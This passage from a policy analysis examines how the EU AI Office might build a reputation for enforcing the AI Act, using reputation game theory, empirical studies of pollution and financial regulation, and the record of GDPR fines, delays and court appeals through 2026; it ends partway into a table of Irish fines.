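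The scheme's main benefit, fewer inspections, also matters less when there are only a handful of leading providers, because the AI Office could watch them all closely. The AI Office may still find it useful to have a group that it watches more closely than the rest. The Commission already expects to send more requests for information to providers that have not signed the Code, whatever their record. To create the incentive Harrington described, the AI Office would have to increase its scrutiny of a signatory after a breach and reduce it once the signatory had shown that it complied.

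### What companies learn from seeing no fine

So far we have assumed that the company knows the chance of a fine. With a new regulator it has to guess, and it will revise its guess as it sees how the regulator behaves. Game theorists worked out how a reputation forms this way by studying a chain store with branches in many towns.

A chain has shops in several towns, and in each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. A price war would hurt the rival, but the chain would also earn less than if it shared the market. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. A price war in the town before cannot change that, so the chain will share there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so no rival should ever fear a price war. The economist Reinhard Selten called this a paradox, because it seems obvious that a chain would fight early rivals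 to frighten off later ones.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt is enough to resolve the chain-store paradox. If rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, a chain that doesn't enjoy them will still fight early rivals to keep later ones unsure. If a rival gains as much from an unopposed shop as it loses in a price war, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain enjoys price wars keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain.

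In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently reached much the same result. They found that a reputation is worth more if its owner can use it often and soon, and that a chain known for price wars rarely has to fight one.

A regulator is in a similar position to the chain. Fining a company takes staff time and years in court, and may lose the regulator political support, so a single fine may not seem worth the trouble. But if other developers are watching, even a regulator that dislikes fines has a reason to impose one early. It has less reason to do so if it cares little about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a sufficiently impatient chain gives way to the first rival, and officials who expect to leave soon might do the same.

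In that model, giving way once destroys the chain's reputation, because a chain that enjoys price wars would never miss one. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation unusually fragile. Real regulators, even strict ones, let some breaches pass, so a company that sees a breach go unpunished has to lower its estimate of the chance that the regulator is strict, but not to zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the revision.

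Suppose companies start with even odds that the regulator is tough. A tough regulator would fine a clear breach 80% of the time, and a weak one 10% of the time. A clear breach then occurs and no fine follows. A tough regulator leaves such a breach unpunished 20% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time, so the chance that this regulator is tough becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

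After a second unpunished breach it would be about 5%. A fine for the first breach would instead have raised it to 89%.

These beliefs determine how likely companies think a fine is. At even odds, a company would expect a 45% chance of a fine for a clear breach, falling to about 23% after one breach goes unpunished. In the earlier example, a fine that takes four years deters only if its chance is at least 31%, so a single case of leniency could stop it from deterring. A fine imposed within a year needs a chance of only 7%, so a quick regulator could look lenient for a while and still deter breaches.

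During a statutory delay, neither a tough regulator nor a weak one can issue fines, so companies still see a 50% chance that the regulator is tough. Their estimate also stays the same if no company breaks the rules, just as rivals in the chain-store model learn nothing about the chain from a town where nobody opens a shop.

Leniency suggests that a regulator is weak only to the extent that a tough regulator would have acted differently. Other companies can draw that conclusion only if the regulator knew of the breach and had the power to act, and if they can see both the breach and the lack of a response. It also matters whether the regulator had a good reason to hold back. Suppose a company publishes a document late, apologises and corrects the mistake within a week. If a tough regulator would let this pass 90% of the time and a weak one 95% of the time, companies that saw a 50% chance that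 the regulator was tough should lower their estimate only to 49%.

A regulator that decides not to fine a company can protect its reputation by explaining why, as long as the explanation would not fit every breach. If the regulator says "The company corrected the mistake within a week", outsiders can check the claim, and the next company may not be able to use the same reason. "The dialogue is constructive" would not help, because any regulator could say it in any case, even if it had stopped trying to enforce the rules.

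A regulator may also tolerate some breaches to win more compliance elsewhere. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, argue that the US Environmental Protection Agency may have done this. The AI Office might overlook a provider's thin training-data summary in exchange for better safety testing. This could be a good trade, but companies that see only the thin summary would wrongly conclude that the Office was just being lenient.

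### Undetected breaches, end dates and slow cases

The 18% figure applies only if the regulator knew about the breach. If a regulator, tough or weak, notices only one breach in four, a tough one fines 20% of breaches and a weak one 2.5%. Seeing no fine then lowers companies' estimate of the chance that the regulator is tough only to 45%. The regulator keeps most of its reputation because it may not have known about the breach.

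This is little comfort, since the chance of a fine was only 11% before and is now 10%. At 10%, the breach in the earlier example becomes profitable after about a year and a half. When a regulator detects few breaches, leniency does not harm its reputation, but the fine is a weak threat. If companies think a tough regulator would also have looked harder, they will treat a missed breach as evidence that this regulator is not tough.

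An announced end date works more like a statutory delay. If a regulator says it will only warn companies until 1 January and then start fining them, it will hold back until then whether it is tough or weak, so companies learn nothing from the lack of fines. They may learn from the announcement itself. If a tough regulator would make such an announcement 40% of the time and a weak one 80%, companies that saw a 50% chance that the regulator was tough would lower it to 33% on the day of the announcement. Companies that planned to comply only when they had to will also wait until the end date.

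The regulator's next decision matters more once the warning period ends. A tough regulator then has fewer reasons to hold back and might fine a clear breach 95% of the time. If the regulator doesn't respond to such a breach, a company that had seen a 50% chance that it was tough would lower that estimate to about 5%. A regulator should therefore announce an end date only if it will be ready to act soon afterwards. The Commission has set no date for moving beyond technical compliance dialogues, and outsiders will find it hard to tell when it considers those talks insufficient.

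A tough regulator may also hold back because it is preparing a strong case. Suppose a tough regulator has a 20% chance of fining a clear breach within one year and an 80% chance within three years, while a weak regulator's chances are 5% and 10%. If a company initially thinks the regulator is equally likely to be tough or weak, it should put the chance that the regulator is tough at 46% after one year without a fine and 18% after three. Companies should therefore judge a regulator's silence against the time a careful case takes, which is longer for a new regulator with untested law than for an old one.

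Kreps and Wilson's model even allows outcomes in which a chain that enjoys price wars gives way at first, because rivals would take an early fight as a sign of weakness. They dismissed these outcomes as not very sensible for a chain store, but the idea is less strange for a regulator. Companies with good lawyers know that a hasty fine that a court later annuls could harm the regulator's reputation more than a year of waiting.

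But waiting protects only the regulator's reputation. While the regulator builds its case, the company gains from the breach unless the regulator gets it stopped or later adds the savings to the fine. The regulator can also show that it is working on a case by taking formal steps, such as requesting information or opening proceedings. These steps help more when a weak regulator would find them hard to imitate. A weak regulator can send a letter as easily as a tough one, so a letter alone should change companies' beliefs only slightly. Preliminary findings are harder to imitate because they take much more work and commit the regulator to a position.

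### The company concerned and the companies that watch

Deterrence works differently on the company that broke the rules than on other companies. The offender knows what it did, what the regulator asked about and how firmly it asked. A private warning may be enough to change its behaviour, particularly if closer scrutiny comes with it, as in Harrington's model. Other companies see only what becomes public, and they use it to update their estimate of what would happen to them if they broke the rules.

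A fine can also have a large effect on other companies. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine for water pollution cut the violation rate across an American state by about two-thirds. A regulator that considers only a fine's effect on the company that pays it will therefore fine too little.

A fine's deterrent effect may not last. Dilmé and Garrett (2019), in *Residual Deterrence*, start from evidence that offending falls for a time after the authorities publicise an enforcement success, then rises again. They explain this by the cost of starting enforcement, which includes hiring specialists and researching the target. On that account, companies can infer from a first fine that the regulator has already paid these costs and could act again cheaply. A new regulator has not yet shown this, and would have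 to show it again from time to time.

Private enforcement has much less effect on other companies. Suppose that a tough regulator responds to 80% of clear breaches and a weak one to 10%, as before, but that half of these responses remain confidential. A company that breaks the rules and hears nothing puts the chance that the regulator is tough at 18%. Other companies also see no response, but they cannot rule out a confidential one, so they put the chance at 39%. Confidentiality therefore makes a weak regulator's leniency harder to detect, but it also means that a tough regulator gets no credit from other companies for half the cases in which it acted.

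## What happened when other regulators warned first or fined early?

Theoretical models can show how a warning or a fine might work, but measuring how strongly companies respond requires field studies. Some useful studies come from pollution control, financial supervision and competition law. They all concern regulators that had been operating for years, so none directly tests how a new regulator should begin.

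### One fine, many mills

Shimshack and Ward found that violations fell by two-thirds after a single fine. They studied 217 American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common pollutants every month, so regulators could detect violations without an inspection. The mills committed 423 violations, but the authorities imposed only 24 fines, or about one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000 and the smallest was $500.

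Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after an authority fined any mill in a state, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across all mills there. They controlled for the season, the size of the mill, its past emissions and lasting differences between states. The reduction at the fined mill itself was only slightly larger, at 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Mills therefore seem to have responded almost as much to another mill's fine as to their own. In the second year the reduction shrank to about 27%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out that the effect had disappeared.

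Larger fines reduced violations only slightly more than smaller ones. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by a further 0.11%, which suggests that doubling a fine would cut them by only about 7%. The mills appear to have learned mainly that the authority was willing to fine at all.

The authorities tend to fine after a bad spell, which may end by itself. That is probably not the main explanation for the result, because unexplained bad spells died out within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that a state that began to fine mills had also become stricter in other ways, for instance after a change of government, and that the mills were responding to the whole change. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone for these violations, so a few unusual states could also have a large influence on the result.

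### Warnings without a fine

The same authorities took 44 formal actions that cost the mill no money, such as notices of noncompliance and orders to correct a problem. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from these on the mill concerned or its neighbours. With so few cases they could have missed a small benefit, but their estimates are precise enough to rule out anything close to the effect of a fine. They did not count warning phone calls or informal advice, so their result is evidence against formal notices, not persuasion in general.

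An earlier study of American steel mills by Gray and Deily, cited by Shimshack and Ward, did find that enforcement actions without fines improved compliance with air pollution rules. But the study left fines out of its analysis, so the improvement may have come from fines that the mills had received or expected.

The US Environmental Protection Agency once kept a watch list of plants that had failed to resolve serious air pollution violations in time. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) estimates that putting a plant on the list lowered its probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points. When the agency made the list public, the probability fell by 15 to 23 points. These are large effects for a measure that cost the plants nothing directly. However, plants on the list already faced frequent inspections and high fines, so the study shows what a warning can add to an existing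 threat of enforcement, but not that a warning works without one.

A warning can also fail because of its tone. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets requires about 7,000 financial intermediaries, firms that arrange financial products for customers, to complete a detailed self-assessment every year. *The Tone from Above* (Van Duin, Dekker and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 experiment in which the regulator let the researchers vary the letters requesting this assessment. Some letters were friendly, offered help and pointed to goals that the firm and the regulator shared. The others were strict and said only where to find information. The researchers compared how complete and precise the answers were, and whether firms answered optional questions.

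Before collecting any data, the researchers had registered a prediction, based on responsive regulation, that the friendly letters would improve the answers on average. The letters made the answers worse, except among firms with a long-term orientation. Friendliness also led long-term firms to give more optional information and short-term firms to give less. The researchers had suspected that short-term firms might take support as a sign of weak enforcement. The pattern also fits Scholz's model, in which cooperation depends on how much a firm cares about its later dealings with the regulator.

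Still, this was a mild test, because the firms had done nothing wrong and simply received a letter and filled in a questionnaire. A company that has broken the law and is talking to its regulator face to face may react differently to a friendly approach.

### Light fines first, heavy fines later

The EPA fines first offenders under its air pollution rules, but it fines plants in "high priority" status far more. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) gives the example of a large Texas oil refinery with a record of minor violations. In 2011 a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery returned to normal treatment in 2013, after investing twice in controlling and monitoring its pollution.

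Escalation helps because the regulator does not know what it costs each plant to comply. A plant that can fix its problem cheaply will do so after a light fine, while one with higher costs will wait until the regulator threatens heavier fines. If the first fine were heavy, the regulator would collect a lot of money from plants that were about to improve anyway and have less left to threaten the others with.

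To measure the benefit, Blundell and colleagues used records of 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. They inferred how burdensome fines, inspections and high priority status were from when plants invested in cleaner equipment. They then simulated how the plants would have behaved under other policies. The amounts below are averages per plant per quarter, including the great majority of plants that never broke the rules.

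| Policy | Plants in high priority status | Fines | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53m |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04m |
| Equal fines for all violators, same pollution | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53m |
| Existing escalation, but double fines in high priority status | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48m |

Without escalation, the EPA would have had to accept 164% more pollution damage or impose about six times as much in fines. The estimate of those fines is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from $1,465 to $6,750, but even the low end is several times the existing level. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines in high priority status would have reduced pollution damage by only about 3%.

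This is good evidence for treating first offences more lightly. However, a single grave violation can also put a plant in high priority status, so part of the gain comes from punishing serious breaches harder rather than from patience with new offenders. The simulation also compares two ways of fining. The study did not examine waiving every first fine or imposing no fines for a regulator's first two years.

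The simulation also assumes that plants correctly predict how the regulator will treat them in each status. This is reasonable for an agency that has enforced the same law for decades, but not for a new regulator.

### More inspections, or better chosen ones

Finding the worst offenders can matter more than inspecting often. In Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, choosing the extra visits at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance in this group rose only slightly.

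Doubling inspections achieved little, probably because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, which directly shows only that doubling inspections had little effect.

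Discretion helped even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further, according to the same model. The experiment supports letting a regulator choose its cases, which responsive regulation requires. It did not test whether the regulator should respond to what it finds with advice or a fine.

### Did responsive regulation work on large firms?

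Ayres and Braithwaite had relied largely on fieldwork. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) tried to test the theory on a large number of companies. They surveyed Australia's largest businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and 999 replied.

Nielsen and Parker found that few firms described tit for tat, in which a regulator becomes tougher when a firm resists and milder when it cooperates. In theory, responsive regulation is supposed to improve both firms' behaviour and their attitude to the law. Where tit for tat did happen, Nielsen and Parker found a little evidence that it improved behaviour, but none that it improved attitudes. For a gentler version of responsive regulation, based on restorative justice (which aims to repair harm and relationships), they found better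 attitudes but no clear change in behaviour.

The survey came shortly after a natural test of the fear that early toughness destroys goodwill. Allan Fels, who chaired the Australian regulator from 1995 to 2003, publicised its cases aggressively, sometimes before they reached court. Business lawyers complained of "trial by media" and warned that companies would stop cooperating. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to find out what the companies themselves thought, and sorted 898 of them into three groups:

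- 46% saw the regulator as threatening, with little fairness or flexibility.
- 35% saw it as unthreatening.
- 19% saw it as both strong and fair.

Companies that saw the regulator as a threat did somewhat more to manage their compliance. Those that saw it as strong and fair did even more, and had better attitudes towards complying. Most companies that had dealt with the regulator directly came away with a higher opinion of it. So toughness did not ruin cooperation, but fairness seems to have improved compliance more than fear alone did.

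These answers deserve some caution. Parker and Nielsen relied on what companies reported about themselves, and only 43% of those they approached replied. They measured how companies managed compliance rather than how often companies broke the law. A company with good compliance staff may also get on better with a regulator, so its opinion of the regulator may be a result of its compliance rather than a cause. Parker and Nielsen thought a company's resources and management style probably mattered more than its view of the regulator.

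In the survey experiment *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues described hypothetical situations to managers and other professionals. They found that the fairness and legitimacy of the authorities affected the answers only where managers dealt with the regulator directly. A regulator with thousands of firms to supervise can deal directly with few of them.

### From paper mills to frontier developers

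There are only about a dozen frontier developers, all rich and closely watched, so they are very different from the companies in these studies. The lesson from the paper mills that applies best to them is that companies learn from what happens to others. Frontier developers have large legal teams and few regulators to follow, so they would be very unlikely to miss a fine on a competitor. However, the two-thirds figure should not be applied to them, because it is an average over 24 fines and the estimated effect ranged from 31% to 75% between states. With a dozen companies and perhaps one early fine, the effect could depend on whether the other companies think their situation is similar to that of the company fined.

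Other developers can judge what a fine means for them only if they understand what the fined company did wrong. A mill's permit set a numerical limit that could be checked against monthly measurements, so the reason for a neighbouring mill's fine was obvious. A fine for failing to publish a training-data summary would be about as clear. A fine for inadequate safety testing would be much less clear unless the Commission explained which tests were missing or badly done. Without that explanation, other developers might attribute the fine to the company's bad relations with the AI Office or to one unlucky mistake.

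How easily a regulator can check a company's reports also affects how the company responds to a fine. Mills could have avoided further fines by under-reporting their discharges, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this. Inspectors could take their own samples, and employees who falsified reports risked prison. An AI developer could more easily improve its paperwork without improving its tests, because outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. The drop in measured pollution after fines is therefore weak evidence that fines would reduce hidden risks from a model.

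The nearest evidence on whether fines matter to companies as rich as frontier AI developers comes from a study of air pollution at 116 paper mills between 1979 and 1990. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. AI developers may respond differently, because they may value a few months' lead over competitors more than any mill owner valued a month of excess pollution.

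Among the mills, an ordinary fine against one had a large effect on the others, and a bigger fine added relatively little. In the air pollution study, raising the top fines further also achieved little. These results suggest that the Commission's first fine need not be near the 3% ceiling to change what other developers expect, though they don't show that a $48,000 fine would deter a company with billions in revenue.

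Escalation transfers less easily to frontier AI. The EPA gave its worst violators a formal status, published the criteria for it, and removed it once they had resolved every outstanding violation. The AI Office could announce a similar policy, but it would have fewer chances to show developers that it responds more harshly to a second offence than to a first. The EPA regulated thousands of plants, so there were always some reoffending, whereas a dozen developers may go years without a second offence.

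With so few companies, targeting mainly means deciding which models and duties to examine closely. The Gujarat result suggests that experienced staff should make that choice, and that examining everything equally often would waste much of their time. It also suggests that good judgement about where to look does not make up for poor measurement.

The Dutch letters are most relevant to the AI Office's preference for informal talks, because both regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them. The friendly letters worked badly on firms that focused on the short term, and a developer racing to lead the market may behave the same way. But the Dutch regulator could not follow up 7,000 questionnaires in person. The AI Office meets the leading developers directly, and Rorie and colleagues found that fairness matters in such contact. It can also notice a vague answer and ask again, and if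 the answers stay vague, it can send a formal request for information.

The studies of warnings conflict less than they first appear to. Formal notices had no visible effect on the mills, in a system where 17 of every 18 violations brought no fine. The watch list did have an effect, but the plants on it already had good reason to expect heavy penalties. The most plausible explanation is that companies respond to a warning when they have seen the regulator follow through on one. A regulator that has never fined anyone can therefore expect its early warnings to work less well than the EPA's.

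## How was the GDPR enforced in its first years?

The GDPR is a closer comparison for the AI Act than pollution law is. It let regulators fine some of the world's richest technology companies a share of their worldwide turnover, and a few of those companies now develop frontier models.

The EU adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016, but companies did not have to meet the new duties until it began to apply on 25 May 2018. Regulators could impose the new fines from that same day, so there was no statutory delay in enforcement like the one in the AI Act's first year. National data protection authorities had already enforced older privacy laws for decades, although with much lower fines, such as the British maximum of £500,000.

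### What regulators promised before May 2018

The French authority, the CNIL, spent much of the two years explaining the law. In *Comment vous aider à être prêts en 2018 ?*, its president, Falque-Pierrotin (2017), told employers that the CNIL would check less in advance and leave more responsibility to companies, backed by very heavy sanctions. CNIL's *Présentation du 38ème Rapport d'activité 2017 et des enjeux 2018* (2018) lists the help the authority had published by then, including a six-step method for preparing, software for assessing privacy risks, and a model register of data processing that had been downloaded 30,000 times. The CNIL's legal helpline took 67,128 calls in 2017.

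In February 2018 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, announced that it would keep rigorously checking the principles that the GDPR had taken over from older law, such as keeping data secure and not storing it for too long. For new duties, such as assessing a project's risks in advance, its inspections would at first mainly help organisations to learn. In the first months, it would not normally start sanction proceedings over the new duties against organisations that acted in good faith, were working towards compliance and cooperated (statement quoted in French by the legal website datenrecht.ch).

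The UK's Information Commissioner made a broader promise. In the blog post *GDPR*, Denham (2017) called fines "a last resort" and dismissed as "scaremongering" the idea that her office would make early examples of organisations for minor infringements. She wrote that only 16 of the 17,300 cases the office concluded in the previous year had led to fines, about one in 1,080. Many of those cases presumably involved no breach, so the figure overstates how lenient the office was. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *GDPR* report, she again called fines a last resort shortly before the law began to apply.

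In joint guidelines in October 2017, the EU's data protection authorities instead advised regulators not to regard fines as a last resort, "nor to shy away from issuing fines", as quoted by another law firm, Kingsley Napley (2018). The British office belonged to the group that adopted this advice, so companies preparing for the GDPR heard contradictory policies from the same regulator.

It was easier to hold the CNIL to its promise than Denham to hers, because the CNIL's excluded companies that had left their customers' data unprotected or refused to cooperate. But the CNIL did not say when "the first months" would end. WSGR Data Advisor's *CNIL announces stricter enforcement* (2019) reported a tougher policy in April 2019, under which sanctions would still depend partly on a company's readiness to cooperate. In January 2020 the CNIL's next president, Marie-Laure Denis, declared the transition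 over, according to the software company Data Legal Drive's *14ème Université des DPO*. Companies might have expected the transition to last until late 2018, but it arguably lasted more than a year longer.

### Lead authorities and their powers

An authority can warn or reprimand a company, order it to change or stop what it is doing, and fine it. It can also combine these measures. The maximum fine for the more serious breaches is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For other breaches, it is 2% or €10 million, again whichever is higher.

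France adds gentler steps before a formal sanction. According to CNIL's *Les procédures de sanction*, its president can close a case, remind an organisation of its duties or send a formal notice to comply. A separate panel decides on reprimands, fines and orders backed by a penalty of up to €100,000 a day. This system is fairly close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, and it gives the CNIL several official ways, unavailable to the AI Office, to record a breach.

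When a company operates across the EU, one national authority takes the lead, usually that of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Ireland therefore leads on Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, Luxembourg on Amazon, and the Netherlands on Uber. A case proceeds as follows:

1. The lead authority investigates, after a complaint or on its own initiative, and writes a draft decision.
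2. It sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object with reasons.
3. If the authorities cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Board's decision binds the lead authority, including on whether the company broke the law and whether the fine should change.
4. The lead authority issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in a national court.

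### The first fines, 2018 to 2020

It is hard to tell from the French figures for 2018 how the CNIL used its new powers. The CNIL received 11,077 complaints that year, up about a third from 8,360 in 2017. But it sent 49 formal notices to comply, according to The National Law Review's *No More Games*, down from 79 the year before. Most organisations that received a notice in 2018 corrected the problem.

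The CNIL also imposed 11 sanctions in 2018, including ten fines, the largest being €400,000 for Uber. But *Contrôles, sanctions, enseignements à tirer de l’activité de la CNIL*, by the law firm Soulier Avocats, notes that the published fines all concerned conduct from before the GDPR applied. Regulators can issue fines under a new law only after breaches happen and they find and investigate them, so a low count in the first year is weak evidence of leniency.

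In January 2019, less than eight months after the GDPR began to apply, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued the first large fine. It fined Google €50 million for not clearly telling users how it used their data and for lacking valid consent for personalised advertising. The CNIL could act alone because Google had no lead authority, as the CNIL found that the company's Irish office did not then take the relevant decisions. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020. The CNIL later fined companies over cookies under a separate law that also let it act alone.

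In July 2019 the UK authority announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million over the theft of customers' data. In October 2020, after hearing the companies and taking the pandemic into account, it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million, reductions of 89% and 81%. The first figures were provisional, like the Commission's preliminary findings under the AI Act, and a regulator that gives companies a fair hearing will sometimes change its mind at this stage. But both sets of figures were public, so other companies could see the reductions.

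Ireland imposed its first GDPR fine in April 2020, nearly two years after the law began to apply, when it fined the child and family agency Tusla €75,000. In December 2020 it fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach late and recording it poorly. That case was the first dispute to go to the Board. Up to August 2021, the fines listed by Ireland's Data Protection Commission totalled only €875,000, although it was the lead authority for several of the world's largest technology companies.

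### From hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions

In the summer of 2021 Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million over its use of personal data for targeted advertising. The investigation had begun in 2019 after a complaint in France, according to Paperjam's *€746m fine*. Luxembourg also ordered Amazon to change its practices, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day it failed to comply.

That August, Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million for telling people too little about what it did with their data. Ireland had planned a much smaller fine, but the Board required it to find additional breaches and fine WhatsApp substantially more, according to PPC Land's *Europe’s top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*. Companies therefore could not rely on a lenient lead authority to keep their fines low.

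Ireland then imposed larger fines. It fined Meta €405 million over Instagram in September 2022 and, in May 2023, €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States. The second was the largest GDPR fine up to then, and the Board had again insisted on it, since Ireland's draft contained no fine. In April 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China and ordered it to correct them (Data Protection Commission, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

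The Netherlands fined Uber €10 million in December 2023, €290 million in July 2024 and nearly €825 million in 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*. The fines concerned different matters (information for drivers, transfers of data abroad, and decisions about drivers made by software), so the rising amounts don't clearly show escalation for repeated breaches. Ireland's treatment of its public health service is a clearer example. In August 2026 Ireland reprimanded the service, ordered it to audit its stores of paper records and fined it €645,000. The Data Protection Commission (2026) counted similar earlier breaches as a reason for a higher fine.

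### How long the cases took

The table shows how long each case took from opening to fine. Some of the Irish starting dates come from inquiry numbers, which appear to contain the year and month of opening. WhatsApp's number, IN-18-12-2, matches the December 2018 date in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026).

| Case | Fine | Opened | Fined | Time |
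|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | €450,000 | January 2019 | December 2020 | 1 year 11 months |
| Amazon | €746m | 2019 | Summer 2021 | about 2 years |
| WhatsApp | €225m | December 2018 | August 2021 | 2 years 8 months |
| Meta, transfers to the US | €1.2bn | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| TikTok, transfers to China | €530m | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
| Facebook and Instagram | €390m | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
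| Uber, automated decisions | €825m | 2020 (complaint) | August 2026 | about 6 years |
| Meta, two decisions | €251m | October 2018 | December 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| Tinder | €11m | January 2020 | November 2026 | 6 years 10 months |

At least one case has been even slower. In 2018 a man complained that Facebook would not give him access to his data in one of its internal databases. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026), the case had only reached a preliminary draft decision by May 2026, with fines of up to €430 million.

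The cross-border procedure, which the EU has since tried to speed up, explains only part of why enforcement was slow. Ireland took two years to write its draft decision on WhatsApp, while the objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision took another eight months. Purely domestic cases can be slow too. In June 2026 Ireland fined its health service €300,000 over a ransomware attack that a hospital had detected in November 2018.

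The AI Office avoids the negotiations between national authorities, but this may save less time than expected because it still has to obtain documents, understand a complicated technical system and write a decision that courts will uphold. If a case took as long as Ireland's Tinder case, and the provider had stopped the breach when the case opened, the five-year time limit on fines would have passed unless the Commission had restarted it with a formal step.

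Delays this long can also weaken deterrence. In the earlier worked example, a breach with a 20% chance of the maximum fine became profitable after about two years and nine months. Six of the nine cases in the table took at least that long to reach a fine, and most of these companies still did not have to pay it.

### What the courts have decided

Ireland's data protection authority cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it. If the company does not appeal, the authority asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine and then gives the company 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, it pays nothing until the court has ruled. A company with good lawyers can therefore keep hundreds of millions of euros for years, which makes an appeal attractive even when it will probably fail.

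By 20 April 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed fines of about €4.04 billion and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Most of the money collected came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. Every larger fine was still under appeal. In September, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that fines totalled about €4.5 billion, with barely €20 million paid. The Commission told the newspaper that it regarded none of the fines as uncollectable, and that many depended on the WhatsApp case (*Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, 2026).

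In the two largest cases they ruled on in 2026, courts mostly agreed with the regulators about the breaches but found fault with the penalties or the orders. So an uncollected fine doesn't necessarily mean that the regulator was wrong about the breach.

Amazon appealed against its €746 million fine in October 2021, and a tribunal rejected the appeal in March 2025. On 12 March 2026 a higher court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but annulled the fine. According to the Luxembourg authority, CNPD (2026), it did so because later case law from the Court of Justice required the authority to examine whether Amazon had been negligent. The authority now has to reconsider the penalty. Amazon had already changed its practices as ordered, though so far it has no fine to pay. The AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so the Commission knows from the start that it has to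 show fault.

WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Data Protection Board's decision. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, saying that WhatsApp could challenge only Ireland's final decision, before an Irish court. The Court of Justice disagreed on 10 February 2026 and sent the case back. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the law, more than seven years after Ireland opened its inquiry. The ruling also means that whenever the Board settles a dispute, companies can challenge its decision in the EU courts as well as challenging the national regulator's final decision in a national court.

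In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the regulator's findings that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the orders to correct its transfers of data to China. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains that the regulator must reconsider the orders because it wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and did not say why TikTok's privacy measures made no difference to them. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the fine still stood, but the first ruling did not settle the amount because the judge dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June (Mulcahy, 2026, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*).

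TikTok had been able to continue the transfers during the appeal. Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute* reported that in April 2026 the Irish Supreme Court left in place a suspension of both the fine and the orders. Continuing the transfers is more serious than paying a fine late, because a regulator can add the profits from a long breach to a fine but cannot undo what happened to users' data in the meantime.

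In the TikTok judgment, the court held that TikTok had to carry out an adequate assessment of whether the data were safe, rejecting its argument that it only had to satisfy itself that they were. The court also held that the regulator could find a breach by identifying a gap in the assessment, without examining Chinese law for itself. If the Court of Justice took the same approach to the AI Act, the Commission could fine a provider for inadequate safety testing without first proving that the model was dangerous. It is far from certain that the Court of Justice would do so, because the TikTok judgment came from a national court interpreting a different law.

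Other cases are still at an early stage. In October 2026 The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) reported that Ireland's Supreme Court would consider preliminary questions in LinkedIn's challenge to a €310 million fine from October 2024. In November Google challenged a new Irish fine of €403 million over users' location data, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

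### A few fines make up most of the total

The Irish authority's own list of fines, as it stood in April 2026, gives these totals by year of decision:

| Year | Fines listed | Total | Largest | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 | €0 | – | – |
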